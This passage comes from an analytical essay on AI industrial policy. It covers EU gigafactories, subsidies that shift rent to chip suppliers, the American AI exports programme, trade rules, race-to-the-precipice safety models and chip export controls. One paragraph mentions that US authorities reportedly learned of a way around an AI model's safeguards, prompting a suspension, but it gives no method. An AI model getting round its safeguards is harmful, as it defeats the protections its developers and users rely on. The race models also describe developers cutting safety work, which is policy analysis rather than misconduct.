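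Public customers will not fill the sites. The consortium's coordinator must be headquartered in the EU and under European control, and a public body must approve sensitive access deals with foreigners. But under the call, large American cloud companies can also sign up as anchor customers, and the services they run there may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the firms with enough demand to make the sites viable are probably the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. Bidders are asked for a plan to bring in more European customers over time. Until that works, Europe would partly be renting out the sites to American AI companies.

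### When a subsidy ends up with the chip supplier

Jota Ishikawa and Barbara Spencer showed in *Rent-Shifting Export Subsidies with an Imported Intermediate Product* (1999) that a subsidy meant to take rent from a foreign rival can also give rent to a foreign supplier. In the earlier example of countries A and B, suppose A's firm now needs one imported chip for each unit it makes, and only one company sells them. B's firm makes its own chips at cost. The supplier sets its price after seeing A's subsidy, and then the two firms choose their output.

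If the supplier charges w above its cost and the subsidy is s, A's firm produces 4 + 2(s − w)/3. The supplier's profit is w times that output and is highest when w = 3 + s/2, so the supplier raises the chip price by half of any subsidy.

| Subsidy per unit | Chip price above cost | A's firm | Country A, after paying the subsidy | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 13.5 |

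The subsidy that earned country A an extra 2 when its firm made everything itself now costs it 4. In this example any subsidy, however small, loses money. A does better if B's firm needs the same chip and the supplier has to charge both firms the same price, because the higher price then hurts B's firm too. The chip price then rises by only a quarter of the subsidy, but even the best subsidy raises A's income only from 4 to about 4.1.

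Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much AI spending reaches a chip supplier. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At Nvidia's recent margin of 56%, over a third of the total cost would become its net income. This share does not measure how much a subsidy raises chip prices. If chips are scarce and the price does not move, a subsidised buyer gets chips that someone else would have bought, and Nvidia gains nothing. The EU's regulation provides for joint contracts for AI processors, which could help the gigafactories bargain with suppliers.

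South Korea's programme funds models more than buildings. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models, gave them computing power and data, and planned to drop teams in stages until two remained. The models were meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A ministry seeking only profit would have had little reason to object to that. The three teams that passed, from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, had released their models' weights, so any Korean company can run the models itself.

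The Korean teams still depend on Nvidia's processors, and the government planned in late 2025 to buy up to 50,000 more. But those processors contain memory chips from the Korean company SK Hynix, so some of the money returns to Korea. Europe has no comparable memory maker.

### Paying for independence

Supporters of sovereign AI can accept most of this and still want the spending. They want hospitals, companies and armed forces to be able to keep using AI if a foreign government objects, and they want better terms from foreign suppliers in the meantime. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has called a European AI "essential for our future independence". On this view a gigafactory is like insurance, which can be worth its price even if the owner never makes a claim.

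A domestic model can save a country money even if nobody uses it. Suppose access to the best foreign model is worth 100 a year to a country, and a domestic model would be worth 70. If the country had no alternative, the foreign supplier could charge up to 100. With the domestic model available, the supplier could charge at most 30, because above that the country would do better to switch. A programme to build the domestic model could therefore cost 40 a year, earn nothing and still pay for itself. But if the country can already download a free open-weight model worth 60, the supplier can charge at most 40 even without a domestic model. The domestic model then saves at most 10, and the programme is worth its cost only if developers might stop releasing free models.

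Competition between suppliers also keeps prices down, but it gives less protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. The US government used this power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

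Foreign and American users alike lost Fable for almost three weeks, until 1 July. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers only had to switch to a weaker one. Mythos, which is better at finding security flaws and was available only to selected organisations, came back for a group of American organisations on 26 June, before any foreign ones. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of getting the offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners.

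The episode supports the argument for independence, though perhaps not for gigafactories. The order applied to people wherever they were, so Fable would have had to be shut off in European data centres too. A country would have needed to hold a model's weights and have computers to run it on. A gigafactory provides the computers, and the EU may give free computing time on them to European projects that build open frontier models. Those models would have to be better than the alternatives users already had in June, which included Anthropic's older models and open-weight models from China.

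It is also unclear how often this will happen. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for access to new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework amounts to licensing. Foreign buyers can't easily judge their risk under rules they have not seen. An industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

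Even a country that takes the risk seriously may do better not to build everything itself. At Huang's figures, €4–5 billion buys roughly a tenth of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, while American developers are building sites of a gigawatt or more. The country could instead specialise in something others need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix has a strong position in memory. Specialising also fits the result that support for products that work with foreign ones is more likely to benefit both countries. It gives a country something to bargain with but also attracts pressure. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after the United States pushed for it.

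The other alternative is to pool money, and Chatham House recommends more cooperation among middle powers to build AI with limited resources. The gigafactories only partly do this, because each member state commits money to sites on its own territory. This encourages several medium-sized sites, although one large site might do more for frontier models. A single site would make the other members dependent on the host country's government. Sharing the model's weights would reduce that dependence, since each member could run its own copy whatever the host decided.

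## Retaliation, trade conflict and the AI race

The earlier game between Boeing and Airbus used invented numbers, but governments have supported both companies for decades. Britain, France, Germany and Spain lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft, and Airbus repaid it through a levy on each plane it sold. If a model sold badly, the governments bore much of the loss. Boeing benefited from NASA and Defense Department research money and from tax breaks in Washington State. In 1992 the governments on both sides agreed to limit this support and capped government loans at a third of a new model's development cost.

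The United States withdrew from the agreement in October 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union (EU) filed its own complaint the same day. The WTO's appeals judges ruled in 2011 that the European loans had caused Boeing to lose sales, and in 2012 that American support had done the same to Airbus. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European exports a year, and in 2020 another allowed the EU to retaliate against about $4 billion of American ones. Both sides put tariffs on aircraft and on unrelated goods such as wine, cheese and spirits. In June 2021 they agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years.

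Both governments subsidised, as in the theory. But they also punished each other with tariffs, which also hurt whisky distillers and cheese makers outside the dispute. The pressure had some effect. In 2020 Washington State ended its special tax rate for aircraft makers, and Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain more interest on loans for its A350. China was developing its own airliner, which gave the two sides a new reason to settle, and their truce included a promise to work together against unfair support in other countries.

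The process took fifteen years. Airbus had decided to stop making the A380, one of the subsidised planes, before the first tariffs took effect. AI developers replace their models within months, so a ruling that slow would come far too late to protect a competitor.

### Does one subsidy cause another?

In *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) examined how often governments answer each other's subsidies across many industries, which a single dispute cannot show. They used records of government measures from Global Trade Alert, a monitoring group. Their best-known finding is that when China, the EU or the United States subsidised a product, there was about a 74% chance that another of the three would subsidise the same product within a year.

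This pattern may not be retaliation, because these governments announce a great many subsidies. If 70% of products would have received a new subsidy from one of the other two in any given year anyway, the first subsidy raised the chance by only four percentage points. Governments also react to the same events. A chip shortage can lead the US and the EU to support chip factories within months of each other even if neither is responding to the other. Evenett and colleagues present their result as a correlation from exploratory analysis.

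*Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,248 industrial policy measures from 2009 to 2023. China, the EU and the United States together took 53% of them, and about 85% of all the measures favoured local firms. The economists used a language model to classify governments' motives, then tested which conditions were associated with new support for a product. Before about 2020, a government was less likely to support a product if other countries supported it. Since then it has been more likely to, especially when its motive is national security or secure supply.

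The earlier pattern fits the simplest export-subsidy model better than the later one does. In the example with two firms choosing quantities, country B's best subsidy is 3 per unit if A pays nothing, but only 2.25 if A pays 3, because A's subsidy makes the market less profitable. In Hashimzade and Sun's model of research subsidies, by contrast, more support at home makes more support abroad worthwhile. Governments might also match subsidies to deter further ones, or because they fear depending on a rival. The change around 2020 is consistent with any of these explanations, but also with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine making every government worry about the same products.

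### Selling American and Chinese AI abroad

The United States is organising its AI exports to compete with China. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up the American AI Exports Program. The order directed the Commerce Department to choose "full-stack" packages from groups of companies, and each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. It also directed agencies to support the chosen packages, as far as the law allows, with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

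The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's trade promotion arm, set out the detailed terms in April in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Officials normally expect at least 51% of the hardware's value to be American, and American owners to control the model. An American company can also build a package on a foreign open-weight model, but not on one from a "country of concern" such as China. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

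On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 groups, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The programme's new name uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now prefers to "AI". American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. A second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

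According to Stan's *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported a day before the announcement that the administration would name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the April call, by contrast, a "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company that supplies the model or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. By letting such companies in, the United States would give up part of the profit to make a sale more likely.

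It is hard to tell how much of a subsidy the programme provides. Chosen packages get priority for diplomatic help, export licence reviews and referrals for government finance, but the call doesn't guarantee any package a loan, a licence or a sale. Faster licensing costs taxpayers little, and it is valuable only because the government restricts exports. With 33 groups, the programme also helps American companies compete with each other, which is good for foreign buyers but reduces the profit any one company can earn. A supplier whose chips are in many of the packages could gain whichever group wins.

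Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme for foreign policy goals, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Supporting such deals would shift no profit from foreign firms, because the American company would have won the business without help. The programme's call for proposals does favour markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, but companies and officials both have reason to describe every deal that way.

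Less is public about how China supports its AI exports. According to Stan, Chinese state media said in October that Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas. This suggests that Beijing wants a say in which companies compete abroad, though clearance is not a subsidy. Three days after Trump signed his order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai and offered to share Chinese AI products with other countries. The conference is held every year, so the proposal may not have been a reply to the order.

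Chinese developers also compete by letting anyone download their models, and some members of Congress want to keep those models out of the US government. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other foreign adversaries, with exceptions for uses such as research. Its sponsors present it as a security measure.

A ban like this would move some business to American developers, but their customers would pay more or use something less suitable. That may be worth it if the models create a real security risk, which depends on how an agency uses them. A model that runs on the agency's own computers doesn't send data to China by default, although it could still contain a hidden flaw.

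### What trade rules cover

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. It also allows complaints about other subsidies for particular firms or industries if they harm another member. American finance for exported servers with mostly American content could break both bans. But the agreement exempts export loans that follow interest rate rules agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country bringing a complaint would also need to show that a particular package received finance on better terms than the market offers.

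These rules cover goods, such as chips. Access to a model over the internet is probably a service, and WTO members have only promised to negotiate about subsidies for services. A government can put an extra duty on imported chips that are subsidised, but it has no similar remedy for a subsidised chatbot or a free download.

WTO members may also break the usual rules to protect essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review such claims, but the United States insists that each country judges its own security interests. When China challenged the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. A ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI is even easier to defend, because China has not joined the WTO's agreement on government purchasing.

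Even a clear ruling may not settle a dispute. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless it has joined a separate appeals arrangement, as the EU and China have but the United States has not.

### Two kinds of race

A subsidy race would not necessarily harm the world as a whole. In the worked example, both producing countries lost when they matched each other's subsidies, but buyers gained more than those countries lost. Cheaper AI could benefit a country with no AI industry in the same way, if its suppliers keep selling to it.

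A race for technological advantage can harm buyers too. Dafoe defines such a race by the large gains from being ahead, which tempt developers to give up safety and transparency for a better chance of leading. He thinks safe AI may require developers to be very cautious before deploying powerful systems, and that competition pushes them to take less care than they should. If a dangerous system causes a disaster, people in countries that never joined the race also suffer.

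Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

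The results are easy to work out when e is 1 and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same range as safety. If none of the n teams knows any team's skill, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/n. If each knows only its own skill, it chooses that skill divided by n. If all the skills are public, the second most skilled team does no safety work, and the most skilled team does only as much as it can without losing its lead. The next table gives the average chance of disaster.

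| What teams know about skill | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| Their own | 67% | 67% + 16% = 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

Adding three more teams raises the risk by about 16 percentage points when teams know their own skill, and by 30 when they know nothing about any team's skill. With more teams, each is less likely to win and the leader is usually less far ahead, so caution is more likely to make a team lose. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger also increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, cuts its safety work to keep a chance of winning. This finding is about knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against letting outsiders inspect a team's safety work.

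The danger falls quickly if the teams are less hostile or if skill matters more. If a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, two teams that know nothing about either team's skill both take full precautions. They also take full precautions at full enmity if skill ranges from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

The model has a single race with one winner, and safety work only slows a team down. Real developers release one AI system after another, several of them share the market, and customers may pay for a reliable product. Dafoe asks whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and cites a model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

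### Can state support make the race safer?

If a small lead is dangerous, a government could reduce the risk by helping the leader. With two teams, e equal to 1 and public skills, the chance of disaster is 60% when the leader is ahead by 0.4. Support that adds 0.3 to the leader's skill cuts it to 30%, while the same support for the second team instead raises it to 90%. If each team's government provides this support, the chance is still 60% and both have spent the money.

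In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model the effect of subsidies on developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, and subsidising the more productive developer is often safer than subsidising a weaker one. This supports backing a leader, but a rival government has little reason to accept second place permanently. National programmes to catch up could increase the danger even when each makes sense for the country funding it.

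Governments can also make support conditional on safety work. The American export programme could do this, because officials already check the ownership and security of every package. The International Trade Administration asks how companies will protect models from attack and considers other ways of reducing risk, but its listed criteria do not require tests of whether a model is itself dangerous. Such a condition would have limited effect, because a leading company could refuse it and sell abroad without the programme's help.

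There is little direct evidence that state support makes developers less careful. Developers that receive a lot of support also tend to face strong competition, so a simple comparison between developers could not separate the effect of support from that of competition. The models give a reason to worry about support that narrows a lead, but they can't show how much safety work a particular subsidy would displace.

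### Security and the chip trade

Dafoe expected security to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic decisions once AI gives a strategic military benefit. He also suggested that if close races are more dangerous, those in the lead should keep their capabilities from spreading. The United States has moved in this direction by restricting sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. A government interested only in profit would want its chip companies to sell to almost anyone who could pay.

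*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, imposes the newest export controls. Chinese companies could previously get around limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. The rule restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply these companies with large amounts of computing power, with the stated aim of making it harder for them to train advanced models. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, because the bureau considers them less of a threat, and this saves some sales that a broader rule would have lost.

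The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their activities. The exemption may make sense for security, since Washington can supervise these companies more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, so a security rule can shift profits even if nobody intended it to.

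Commerce meanwhile agreed in November to allow tens of billions of dollars of advanced chip exports to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). It has also approved some sales to China, including sales of the H200 chips on which the government planned to collect 25%. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that data on these approvals raised doubts about the security reviews, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of failing to enforce its own controls, according to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

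Selling chips to China can be consistent with a security policy. Supporters of sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chip makers of customers. Export controls reduce that dependence and give Chinese chip makers something close to the protected home market that helped Japan's memory industry. But Chinese developers who buy more computing power can narrow the American lead, and in the race models the danger is greatest when the lead is small.

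Security concerns have therefore become strong enough to stop profitable sales, and in June 2026 they led to two American models being taken off the market. But they do not yet dominate in Dafoe's sense. If the US government saw AI chips mainly as weapons, it would be unlikely to allow their sale to its main rival in return for a 25% fee.
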